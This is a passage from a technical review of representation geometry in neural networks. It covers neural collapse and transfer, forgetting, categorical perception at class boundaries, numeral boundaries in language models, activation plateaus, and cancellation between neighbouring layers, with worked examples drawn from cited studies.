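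The result for collapse is convincing within a narrow range. Only one penalty strength worked. Training failed when the penalty was ten times stronger, and weaker penalties had little effect. With data augmentation (randomly cropped and flipped images), accuracy reached 94%, but the penalty no longer prevented collapse. So the experiment shows that a network can reach 78% accuracy without tight clusters, but not whether one can reach 94% without them. The ordinary runs also had no weight decay, so they may not have collapsed fully.

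The claim that flatness is necessary is less well supported. In one run with a milder penalty, the loss stayed sharp but validation accuracy was only slightly below 78%. In another run, with a tighter limit on the weights, accuracy was about 75%. The flatness measure also depends on the network's uncertainty, 1 − Σp_k², and the size of its weights. Raising the measure changes both, and either change could lower accuracy.

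### Why collapse leads to flatness

Han and colleagues also prove that collapse can produce a flat loss, which explains why the two often appear together. Suppose the last layer has collapsed perfectly, so that each centred class mean m_k has length M and the output weights are w_k = s·m_k.

1. In a simplex frame, m_c · m_c = M² and m_j · m_c = −M²/(K−1) for any other class j. The right score therefore exceeds every wrong one by g = sM²K/(K−1).
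2. Each wrong class gets a probability of e^(−g)/(1 + (K−1)e^(−g)).
3. The flatness measure is then at most s²K³M⁴e^(−g)/(1 + (K−1)e^(−g))², provided that no uncentred class mean is longer than M.
4. Training can keep lowering the loss by increasing s. The exponential eventually shrinks much faster than s² grows, so the measure goes to zero.

For ten classes with M = 1 and an overall mean of zero, the measure is 8.7 at s = 1, 38 at s = 3, 0.27 at s = 10 and 0.00002 at s = 20. The clusters are perfect in all four cases, so collapse allows a flat loss but doesn't guarantee one.

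The proof does not require the labels to be correct, so a network that collapses on random labels could also reach a flat loss without learning anything that applies to new images. Han and colleagues accept that flatness helps only if the training representations resemble those of new inputs and nearby representations share a label. In their grokking runs, this resemblance improved just as validation accuracy began to rise, so we cannot tell from the timing alone that flatness caused the rise.

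Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, give tight clusters a larger role, but they consider all possible inputs of a class, not only those in the training set. They scale representations so that the longest has length 1. Let V be the variance within a class, and let a be how far the class mean lies on the correct side of the boundary with another class. The probability that the other class scores higher on an input from this class is at most 1/(1 + a²/V). With a = 0.5, this bound is 50% for V = 0.25 and about 4% for V = 0.01.

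Tight clusters of new inputs are therefore enough for low error if their means lie on the correct side, but they aren't required, because a wide cluster can lie there too. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the variance measured on training data approximates V when there are enough examples for the network's complexity. They also show that this variance can keep shrinking long after the network fits its training data, with a delay that depends on weight decay. This could explain grokking without contradicting the ResNet experiment.

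### Transfer to new classes

Collapse might also help a network separate classes that it never trained on. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure each pair of classes by

(Var_1 + Var_2) / (2‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²)

where Var is the average squared distance from a class mean. They prove that a small value on training data carries over to new examples if each class has enough training examples and the class means stay apart. It also carries over to new classes if there are many training classes and the new ones come from the same distribution.

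If the value is small for the new classes, a few examples are enough to classify them. With k new classes and n examples of each, the nearest-mean rule has an expected error of at most 16(k−1)(1 + 1/n) times the pairwise value. For five classes with five examples each, the factor is 76.8, so this general bound is informative only if the pairwise value is below about 0.013. Much tighter bounds hold for Gaussian clusters.

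Image classifiers were trained on 5 to 60 classes and frozen, then a new linear layer was fitted to five unseen classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a wide ResNet reached 58% accuracy with one example per class and 72% with five, where guessing would give 20%. The pairwise value fell during training for training images, test images of the same classes, and images of new classes. For new classes, it stayed relatively large on every dataset except EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters.

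Galanti and colleagues say that collapse generalizes to new data, while Hui and colleagues say that it does not occur on test data. Their measurements are compatible. Galanti's group emphasizes that the collapse measure falls on test data, and Hui's group emphasizes that it stays well above zero. *Neural Collapse* reports that the test value on Mini-ImageNet was about ten times the training value.

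Networks trained on more classes had tighter clusters for new classes and higher accuracy on them, but looser clusters for their training classes. This is better evidence for training on many classes than for making the training clusters as tight as possible.

Hui and colleagues found that further collapse can harm transfer. They trained networks on two broad classes, odd and even digits or animals and objects, and saved them at several stages. They then fine-tuned each saved network on the original classes. Networks that were more collapsed when saved had lower final test accuracy. If collapse were complete, ten equally common classes would shrink to two points, and no classifier using only those points could exceed 20% accuracy. The earlier experiment with five merged labels showed that real networks can stay far from this limit.

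### Learning a second task

Training on a second task can ruin a network's answers on the first even if its representations still separate the old classes. Suppose two classes lie at (2,0) and (-2,0), and the output layer reads the first coordinate. If later training moves them to (0,2) and (0,-2), they are as far apart as before, but that output layer can no longer distinguish them. A test therefore needs several measurements:

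1. Before the second task, record held-out inputs from the first task. Compute their class means and scatter ratio, the network's accuracy and the accuracy of a linear probe.
2. Train on the second task, then run the same inputs again.
3. Measure how far each class mean moved compared with the distances between class means, and recompute the scatter ratio.
4. Score the network's own output again, then fit a new probe and score it on inputs not used for fitting.

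Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, distinguish shallow forgetting, a drop in the network's own accuracy, from deep forgetting, a drop in the accuracy of a refitted probe. They trained networks on sequences of image tasks with replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into later training. Storing a small number of examples largely prevented deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting declined slowly as they stored more, and the gap between the two closed only when they stored nearly all the old data. Pretrained networks showed almost no deep forgetting even with little replay.

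One experiment split CIFAR-100 into four tasks, stored 5% of the old data and put a layer of only ten units before the output. The losses, in percentage points, were:

| Setting | Shallow forgetting | Deep forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| New classes, one shared output layer | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Same labels, new kinds of input | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Separate output layer for each task | 18.5 | 14.9 |

The features degraded less than the output did, but they still degraded a lot. The narrow layer makes this an unusually hard case. The probe also had access to the full dataset, so its score measures what someone with the old data could recover, which is more than the network can recover on its own.

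Lanzillotta and colleagues use collapse theory to explain both kinds of forgetting. Without replay, the old class means soon lose almost all of their component along the directions that separate the current classes, so in this respect they look like classes the network has never seen. Once the output weights align with the current means, training changes only those directions. The remainder of the old class means lies outside those directions, and weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay.

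In the ResNet runs on CIFAR-100, ηλ was 0.00001, so weight decay would shrink this remainder by only about 14% over a task of about 15,600 steps. Weight decay can erase old categories, but it can also protect them, because it limits the growth of the current class means, which would otherwise add to the spread of the old classes.

With replay, each old class can be modeled as a mixture of collapsed and forgotten representations. Under this assumption, any nonzero collapsed share π provably keeps the classes separable in the long run. However, the guaranteed separation can be very small, because the ratio of squared distance between classes to spread within them scales as π²/(1−π)². This factor is 1 for π = 0.5 but about 0.012 for π = 0.1.

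Replay can preserve the features without preserving the output because a few stored examples collapse more tightly than the class they represent. Many boundaries then separate the stored examples perfectly, but most of these boundaries cut through the wider range of old inputs. The means of the stored examples also lie too far from the overall mean. Classifiers built from the stored examples' means and covariances were less accurate than those built from the true ones.

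### What to report

A claim that a network has stable categories is incomplete unless it specifies the data, the checkpoint (the saved weights) and the kind of change tested. The result can depend on the checkpoint. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) measured neural collapse, in which the representations of examples in the same class converge, in ResNet-50 and BERT-Base over training runs of standard length. After the first few epochs, the measure levelled off on the training data and stayed within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data, with no strong evidence of collapse. Much longer training could have produced a different result.

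A careful report might read, with invented numbers: "At epoch 200, the scatter ratio was 0.02 on the training images and 0.30 on 10,000 held-out images, using the training means for both. After 50 epochs on a second task without replay, accuracy on the first task had fallen by 60 points with the original output layer and by 8 points with a refitted probe." These results describe stability under new inputs and further training. Stability under small changes to the activations, or under repeated application of a map, needs separate tests.

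## Locating the boundary between two categories

The measures so far show where a category's inputs lie, but not what happens between two categories, where an input could belong to either. Psychologists have studied such boundaries in speech since the 1950s, and researchers have adapted their method to networks.

### Categorical perception in speech

A synthesizer can turn "ba" into "da" in equal steps by changing how one resonance of the voice moves at the start of the syllable. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, describe a 1957 study by Liberman and colleagues in which American listeners heard such sounds and told a "ba" from a "da" more easily than they told apart two "ba" sounds that differed physically by the same amount. In categorical perception, the label changes abruptly along an even series, and neighbouring items are easiest to tell apart near that change,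 so perceived distances stretch across the boundary and shrink within each category.

Experiments never fully confirmed the early account that listeners can compare sounds only by their labels, and so can't distinguish two sounds with the same label. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes a study that tracked listeners' eyes as they heard sounds between "beach" and "peach". Even when listeners chose the picture of the beach, they looked at the peach more if the sound was slightly closer to "peach". In a network too, we should expect the distance between representations to peak at the boundary but not fall to zero elsewhere.

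### The procedure for networks

1. Choose two inputs from different categories, preferably ones held out from training, and build a series of small steps from one to the other. Averaging the pixels of two images would only superimpose them. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal instead used an autoencoder, which compresses each image into a short code. They interpolated between the two codes and decoded each intermediate code into an image.
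2. Run the series through the trained network, and record every layer and the predicted probabilities.
3. For each layer, compute the distance between neighbouring items. The cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations, makes layers of different widths comparable.
4. Plot this distance along the series, and mark where the predicted label flips.
5. Repeat the measurement on the raw inputs, on an untrained copy of the network, and on series that stay within one category.
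6. Average over many series, aligned at the flip.

The baselines matter because equal steps in the autoencoder's code can produce unequal changes in the image. If the image changes fastest near the flip, even an untrained network could show a peak there.

The final probabilities have to change quickly somewhere to get from almost 0 to almost 1, so a peak in their rate of change is unsurprising, and the hidden layers are a better test. Changing the input gradually from one category to the other produces only activations that come from actual inputs, whereas interpolating between activations inside a model can produce states that no input would cause.

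### Where the peak appears

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on single numbers, each drawn from one of two overlapping Gaussian distributions. After training, input steps of equal size changed the network's representation most near the boundary between the two categories.

They then trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and made a series of images that gradually morphed a 4 into a 9. Before training, the distance between the network's representations of neighbouring images was roughly constant along the series. After training, the distance peaked where the label changed from 4 to 9, and the peak was sharper in the second layer than in the first.

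A larger test used 1,650 series of digits and a network with three hidden layers. On average, all three layers showed a peak, and it grew with depth. The researchers selected these series from 4,500 pairs, keeping a series only if the two digits together received more than 95% of the probability throughout and the boundary was not too close to either end. The average therefore describes clean transitions between two digits, which many pairs do not have.

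A convolutional network trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs was about 95% accurate. Each test series was a loop from a dog to a cat, to a second cat, to a second dog and back to the first dog, so it included changes both within and between categories. The early layers had no clear peak at the boundaries, and their largest response came when a tongue appeared in the picture. Late convolutional layers responded to changes within a category, but their response peaked between cats and dogs. The last hidden layer barely separated images unless they were on opposite sides of the boundary.

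In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern using a different measure, how much a layer enlarges a small patch of input space. This factor is √det(JᵀJ), where J is the Jacobian of the representation with respect to the input. For a single input number, it is the speed at which the representation moves as that number changes. In an infinitely wide, one-layer network with random weights, the factor depends only on the input's distance from the origin, so it cannot follow a class boundary. Training enlarged the areas along the boundaries in simple two-dimensional tasks, and deep residual networks behaved similarly on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some enlargement also appeared in a network trained without labels, so a classification loss isn't the only possible cause.

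### Why training should stretch the boundary

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive the effect from the cross-entropy loss. Let Y be the category, S the input and R the last hidden representation, which includes some random noise. The mutual information I(Y, R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about Y. The average loss then splits into three parts:

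average loss = H(Y|S) + [I(Y, S) − I(Y, R)] + D

- H(Y|S) is the uncertainty about the category that remains even when the input is fully known. Training cannot change it.
- The bracket is the information about the category that the network loses on the way from the input to R.
- D is the average mismatch between the network's output probabilities and the best possible probabilities given R.

Only the bracket depends on how well the hidden layers encode the category. Minimizing it is the same as maximizing I(Y, R).

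The next step assumes that a few underlying features determine the representation, that the layer has many more units than there are features, and that the noise is small. With one feature x, such as the position along a series from 4 to 9, the information is approximately

I(Y, R) ≈ I(Y, X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

where X stands for the feature as a random quantity and p(x) is how often each value occurs. The two new terms are Fisher informations, which measure how strongly a probability distribution changes when x changes slightly.

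The neural Fisher information F_code measures how easily a small change in x can be detected from the representation R. If unit i has average activity f_i(x) and every unit has independent Gaussian noise of variance s², then F_code(x) = (1/s²) Σ_i (df_i/dx)². This is the squared speed at which the average activity moves as x changes, divided by the noise variance.

The categorical Fisher information F_cat describes the categories themselves:

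F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x)

Here P(y|x) is the true probability of category y at x, and P′ is its slope. F_cat is large near a boundary, where a small step in x changes the probable category, and small deep inside a category.

The network loses the most information where F_cat is large and F_code is small. If its total sensitivity is limited, it should therefore be most sensitive near the boundary. The best F_code is proportional to F_cat if the limit is on the information that R carries about x, and to the square root of F_cat if the limit is on the average of F_code.

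### Two Gaussian categories

Suppose two equally common categories have Gaussian distributions centred at c and −c, with the same standard deviation σ. The probability of the category centred at c is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2cx/σ²))

Its slope is (2c/σ²) P(1 − P). Putting this into the definition gives

F_cat(x) = (4c²/σ⁴) P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 1/2, so F_cat peaks at the boundary, x = 0. For c = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, the values in the one-dimensional experiment above, the factor in front of P(1 − P) is 16. The last two columns give the best F_code relative to its value at the boundary.

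| x | P(x) | F_cat | Limit on information about x | Limit on average F_code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 3.15 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Unequal variances shift the peak of F_cat. For any two categories, F_cat equals P(1 − P) times the squared slope of the log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)). With equal variances, this slope is constant, so P(1 − P) alone determines where F_cat peaks. If one category is wider, the log-odds become steeper on its side of the boundary. Just past the boundary, P(1 − P) has only begun to fall while the slope is still rising, so F_cat peaks inside the wider category.

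For categories centred at −1 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at −0.09 and F_cat peaks at 0.01. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the boundary is at 0.24 and the peak at 0.81. The gap between boundary and peak is small for compact categories but can be large for broad, unequal ones. The boundary, where the label flips, and the peak, where stretching is greatest, should therefore be measured separately.

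The peak also depends on how we space the items in the series. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that the information formula stays the same under any reversible change of coordinate, because F_cat and F_code change by the same factor. If we spaced the items so that F_cat was constant, a network with F_code proportional to F_cat would show no peak. A claim that a network stretches the boundary therefore needs a reference scale, such as distances in the input.

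To test the theory, researchers added noise to the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and calculated F_code along a series of 31 images from a 4 to a 9. Averaged over ten training runs, F_code was highest near the boundary. The cosine distance followed almost the same curve, up to a constant factor. This makes sense because 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2 for small θ, so the cosine distance, like F_code, grows with the square of the movement.

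The derivation assumes that categories overlap and that training uses the full data distribution instead of a finite sample. It also requires noise, because without it a layer that sent different inputs to different points would lose no information, however it stretched the space. Many of the 2021 networks were trained with dropout, which supplies this noise. In a control without dropout, the separation between categories still increased with depth, though slightly less steeply. Noise may therefore strengthen the effect without being its only cause.

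### Numerals in language models

Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, looked for a similar boundary between one-digit and two-digit numbers. The study registered its hypotheses before collecting data and tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. Each number from 4 to 20 appeared in four sentences, such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and Cacioli averaged its representations over these sentences. For each layer, this gave a table of cosine distances between all pairs of numbers, to compare with five models of distance:

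- Logarithmic: |log x − log y|, so that 4 and 5 are further apart than 14 and 15.
- Logarithmic plus a jump: the same distance, plus 1 if the pair straddles the boundary.
- Logarithmic times a factor: the same distance, enlarged in proportion if the pair straddles the boundary.
- Purely categorical: 0 on the same side and 1 on opposite sides.
- Linear: |x − y|.

In the main test, adding the jump improved the rank correlation with the measured distances in all six models, in every layer chosen for the main analysis. The same was true for a jump at 100, with numbers from 70 to 130. The table gives the average gain in correlation, including for control splits at 150, where the number of digits stays the same, and at 43 °C, which separates no obvious categories.

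| Model | 10 | 100 | 150 (control) | Hot/cold, about 22 °C | 43 °C (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | 0.017 | -0.062 | -0.062 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | 0.016 | -0.069 | -0.065 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.042 | -0.038 | -0.061 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.279 | 0.016 | -0.027 | -0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.162 | 0.012 | -0.009 | -0.063 |
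| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | -0.039 | -0.055 |

Two further measurements support a boundary at 10. Whether a pair straddled 10 explained 5% to 27% of the variance in distance beyond what logarithmic distance explained. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps, whereas a purely logarithmic scale would make it only 1.05 times as long. At 15, a control position, the ratio was between 0.92 and 1.07.

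The gains in correlation are weaker evidence of a boundary at 10 than at 100. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gain at 10 is barely larger than the gain at 150, a control where there should be no boundary. Cacioli suggests that the boundary at 100 may affect the result at 150. The change in the tens digit at 150 may also contribute.

Adding a jump at 15 made the fit worse in all six models, but this control is not well matched to the test at 10. The test used numbers from 4 to 20, whose natural logarithms differ by at most 1.61, so a jump of 1 is moderate. The control used numbers from 11 to 19, whose logarithms differ by at most 0.55. A jump of 1 is larger than any of these differences, so putting it in the wrong place worsens the fit more. A fairer control would keep the numbers from 4 to 20 and move the jump to 7 or 14, for example.

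The jump also exceeds all other differences in the ranges around 100 and 150, so these two tests are more comparable. The gain at 100 is at least six times the gain at 150 in every model. This is good evidence that the models represent two-digit and three-digit numbers differently.

### Input format or a learned category

Cacioli concludes that a break in the input format is enough to produce the effect, without any knowledge of the category. In four of the models, the number of tokens changes at both boundaries. Gemma, for example, encodes "9" as one token and "10" as two. An untrained network might therefore already separate the numbers on either side of each boundary. The study did not include untrained copies of the models, which would have tested this directly.

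The two Llama models complicate this explanation, because their tokenizers encode 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. Cacioli infers that a change in the number of characters is sufficient to produce the effect. But a Llama model receives a learned vector for each token instead of its characters, and nothing about the token for "10" marks it as two digits long. The model must have learned the difference from how text uses these numbers. At 100, both Llama models also had larger gains than Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, so a change in token count is not clearly associated with a larger effect.

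The models did not necessarily learn the concept of a two-digit number. When asked to classify the numbers, Gemma switched its answer at exactly 10 and Qwen at 11 or 12, but the other models showed no usable boundary. Some of those models mostly chose the answer in the same position, so the question may have been a poor test of what they represent.

The comparison with temperature was meant to separate the effect of format from that of meaning. "Hot" and "cold" are familiar categories, but the numbers on either side of 22 °C have the same format. Cacioli had predicted an effect comparable to the one for numerals, but adding a jump at 22 °C made the fit worse in all six models. However, the hot/cold split did better than the control at 43 °C in four models, by 0.016 to 0.054, which is similar in size to several of the gains at 10. This difference is only suggestive because the controls used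 a narrower range of temperatures, but it makes the null result less clear.

The temperatures also ran from −20 to 100, which adds other format changes, such as the loss of the minus sign at zero. These changes could hide a modest jump at 22. Hot and cold also have no sharp border in ordinary use, and the theory predicts strong stretching only where category membership changes quickly. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that learned meanings produce such boundaries. As better tests, Cacioli proposes using categories with sharper borders, such as singular and plural, and splitting the same numerals into tokens in different ways.

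## Perturbing activations to find stable regions

Researchers can morph one image into another because an image halfway between a 4 and a 9 can still look like a digit, but nothing lies halfway between the words "very" and "in". To find boundaries in language models, they therefore mix the activations from two prompts and let the remaining layers process the mixture. They can also push a single activation in any direction and measure how far it moves before the output changes.

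### Interpolating between two activations

1. Choose two prompts, and record the residual stream after an early layer at the last token of each. Call these two vectors A and B.
2. Run the first prompt again, but replace the activation at that layer and token with A + a(B − A). This is A when a = 0, B when a = 1, and the midpoint when a = 0.5.
3. Run the remaining layers and record the last layer's output, F.
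4. Compute how far the output has moved: d(a) = ‖F(A + a(B − A)) − F(A)‖.
5. Repeat this for many values of a, divide each distance by d(1), and plot the result against a.

The curve always starts at 0 and ends at 1, so only its shape is informative. If it is flat near both ends and jumps in between, small changes to A or B barely affect the output, and the line from A to B crosses a boundary between two stable regions. Researchers call the flat stretches activation plateaus. If the curve is a straight line, the output changes at a constant rate from A to B.

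Janiak and colleagues take a straight line as a sign that A and B lie in the same stable region. The curve alone can't show this, because dividing by d(1) removes the size of the total change. Suppose the remaining layers compute tanh(5x) from a single number x. Between x = -1 and x = 1, the relative distance is 0.7% at a = 0.25, 50% at a = 0.5 and 99.3% at a = 0.75, which is a plateau with a jump. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1, which both lie on the upper plateau, the relative distance is 62% at the midpoint. That looks fairly straight, but the output changes by less than 0.0002. Layers that computed 5x would also give a straight line, although they have no plateaus. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare d(1) with its value for other pairs.

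If the prompts differ in more than the last token, the end of the curve also doesn't reproduce the second prompt's output, because the later attention layers still attend to the rest of the first prompt.

### Sharper regions in larger and longer-trained models

*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) reported plateaus in a small, early language model. Janiak and colleagues then did the first systematic study of them across model sizes and stages of training.

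They began with six hand-written pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B. The three pairs that they considered similar, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves. The three dissimilar pairs gave plateaus with a jump. One dissimilar pair ended in "call her" and "call him". These are close in meaning, but the model's top prediction was "mom" after the first and a full stop after the second. In the dissimilar pairs, the difference in score between the two top predictions followed much the same curve as the output distance, so the jump reflects a change in what the model predicts.

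For the main experiment, they drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and tested 50 evenly spaced values of a for each pair. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They measured sharpness as the steepest slope of the relative distance, which is 1 for a straight line. Median sharpness rose with model size in both families. In the OLMo models, the curves were nearly straight before training and grew sharper during training, levelling off earlier in the smaller model.

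The median can rise because more pairs have a boundary between them or because existing boundaries become narrower. To look at the regions more directly, Janiak and colleagues took a flat slice through three activations and coloured each point by how closely the model's output there matched its outputs at those three. Before training, the colours blended smoothly. During training, patches of solid colour appeared and their borders sharpened. In some slices, one patch seemed to split into two.

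The stable regions are much larger than the pieces into which individual units divide the space. In a ReLU network, each on/off pattern of the units defines a polytope, a flat-sided piece within which the network is a linear function. Qwen2 instead has gates, which are units that scale the output of other units. Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of each interpolation in Qwen2-0.5B and found that hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had changed sign, while the output typically crossed one boundary. The count leaves out gates that changed sign and changed back, so the line may cross even more polytopes. The count also doesn't measure the size or number of the stable regions.

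They suggest that the regions correspond to distinctions in meaning, but part of their evidence has a simpler explanation. Random pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently shared their last token, and those above 10 did not. One low-slope pair ended in "Jockey to the" and "barely paid the", which have little in common except the last word. After a single layer, the activation probably still depends heavily on the last token. The test may therefore show that passages with different last words tend to lie in different regions, whatever the passages mean.

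Janiak and colleagues saw similar plateaus in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### Real and artificial starting points

Plateaus would be weak evidence of trained categories if every point in the space had one. Heimersheim and Mendel tested this in GPT-2 small by pushing activations in random directions and measuring the change in the next-token probabilities with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The probabilities barely changed until a real activation had turned by about 40°, but they changed immediately when the starting point was a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

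They expected this because of a theory of error correction. Many researchers believe that language models use superposition, representing more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. Each active feature then causes a little false activity in others, which the network needs some way to suppress. A random push would look like this false activity because it spreads thinly over many features. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, a random push of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.04 along any given direction.

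Heimersheim and Mendel warn that there may be trivial explanations, and that their result might only show that GPT-2 behaves oddly when its activations are unlike any it normally produces. The choice of controls is therefore important:

- **Length.** A straight push changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Turning the activation while keeping its length constant removes the second effect.
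- **Direction.** GPT-2 reacted much less to pushes drawn evenly from all directions than to pushes with the covariance of real activations. Evenly drawn directions are therefore a poor baseline, since almost any realistic direction would look special next to them.
- **Artificial activations.** A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial activations from such directions. These did not have plateaus like those around real activations, so a plausible mixture of features is not enough to produce one.

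Heimersheim and Mendel reported that activations left the plateau sooner when pushed towards another real activation than when pushed in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then introduced a new baseline, a random direction that does not involve the original activation. Heimersheim later wrote that baseline effects might largely explain the earlier difference.

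### Where plateaus form

In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the effect through the 36 layers of GPT-2 Large. They interpolated at one layer and recorded the activations at every later one. Each layer made the plateaus a little flatter and the boundary a little steeper. The number of layers between the interpolation and the recording mattered most, although earlier layers had a somewhat stronger effect than later ones.

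A sharp boundary can build up over several layers that each have only a mild effect. Suppose each layer moves a point that is a fraction a of the way from A to B to 3a² − 2a³, a gentle S-shaped curve. A point a quarter of the way from A to B moves to 15.6% after one layer, 6.6% after two and 1.2% after three. The midpoint stays at 50%, but the slope there grows from 1 to about 3.4 after three layers. Real layers differ from one another, so this is only an illustration.

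Each layer consists of attention and an MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each token on its own. To separate their effects, Shinkle and Heimersheim then froze one at a time, replacing its output with its average over all steps of the interpolation so that it could no longer respond to the change. Freezing the MLPs eliminated the plateaus, while freezing attention made little difference.

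The MLPs were also most sensitive at the boundary. The overall size of their Jacobians peaked where the output jumped, and more of their neurons switched on or off there per unit of distance. The peak grew narrower in deeper layers, partly because earlier layers had already pulled most of the points towards A or B and left few near the boundary.

Plateaus also appeared, with almost identical curves, in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalization, the step that rescales activations before each part of a layer. Normalization may still help produce plateaus in ordinary models, because the modified model started as a standard one and further training could have shifted that role to other parts of the model.

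In image classifiers, the effect also grows with depth. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues measured how much each of four successive blocks in a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 enlarges small patches of input space. Along lines between images, the difference in enlargement between the decision boundary and the images at either end was smallest in the first block and largest in the last. The network also enlarged areas near misplaced boundaries, but not areas between three correctly classified images of the same class. So the enlargement follows the network's own classifications, much as in categorical perception. These measurements cover only lines and flat slices through a space of 3,072 dimensions, and interpolation between activations has the same limitation.

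### Layers that cancel part of the previous layer

Error correction could also mean that one layer removes something the layer before it added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for this in ordinary text, without perturbing activations. For each token, they computed the cosine between the vectors that two layers add to the residual stream. A negative cosine means the later layer partly reverses what the earlier one added.

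Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between neighbouring layers was around -0.2 in five of seven model families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or positively aligned. A cosine of -0.2 is large in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where the cosine between independent random vectors is rarely more than 0.05 from 0. The negative cosine was absent 5% of the way through OLMo 7B's training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it.

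To test whether the next layer responds directly to the earlier one, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution to the stream by factors from 0 to 2. The larger the contribution, the more strongly the next layer opposed it, in a nearly linear relation. When they removed the contribution, the next layer partly restored it, most clearly early in the network.

The Jacobian J of the next layer shows which directions it opposes. They averaged J with its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and computed the eigenvalues of the result. If a push δ lies along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the layer adds λδ along that direction, which leaves (1 + λ)δ in the stream. The push vanishes at λ = -1, stays the same at λ = 0 and grows by half at λ = 0.5. (The layer may also add something in other directions, which these eigenvalues do not show.)

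Patrawala and colleagues looked at the 50 directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly. In neighbouring layers with the correction, the eigenvalues clustered around -1 and 0.5, so the next layer cancels some parts of the earlier contribution almost completely and strengthens others. In neighbouring layers without the correction, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. The researchers propose, but did not test, that one layer writes several possible features and the next uses the context to remove the wrong ones. For "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million".

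Plateaus can occur without this cancellation. GPT-2 and Phi were the two model families that lacked it, but other researchers found plateaus in both. Error correction between neighbouring layers and resistance to external perturbations may therefore be separate mechanisms, even though MLPs appear to be mainly responsible for both.

### One concept or a mixture of two

If plateaus come from error correction that protects features, a model should respond sooner to a push along a single feature than to an equally large push along a mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned this prediction into a number. They rotate an activation x towards a direction by an angle α, keeping its length constant:

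x(α) = cos α · x + sin α · ‖x‖ · v

where v has length 1 and is perpendicular to x. They usually apply the push after layer 2 and measure the change in the second-to-last layer. The plateau breaks at the smallest angle for which the median change over 30 inputs passes a threshold.

For two perpendicular directions, let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which each breaks the plateau on its own. A mixture cos φ · v₁ + sin φ · v₂ breaks it at some angle α. They then fit the exponent p in

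(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The exponent p describes the shape of the plateau's edge, not how fast the response grows with a larger push. With p = 2, the edge is a circle in these rescaled coordinates, so mixtures of the two directions break the plateau as easily as either direction alone. With a larger p, the edge bulges towards a square, and mixtures need a larger push. If both single directions break the plateau at the same angle, an equal mixture needs a push (measured by sin α) 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large.

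The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B. The last column follows from this formula and the mean p.

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasts between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 6.2% |
| Frequently active directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 4.3% |
| Directions optimized to change later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 3.3% |
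| Average differences between random pairs of activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 0.8% |
| Directions of greatest variance | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 0.5% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 0.5% |

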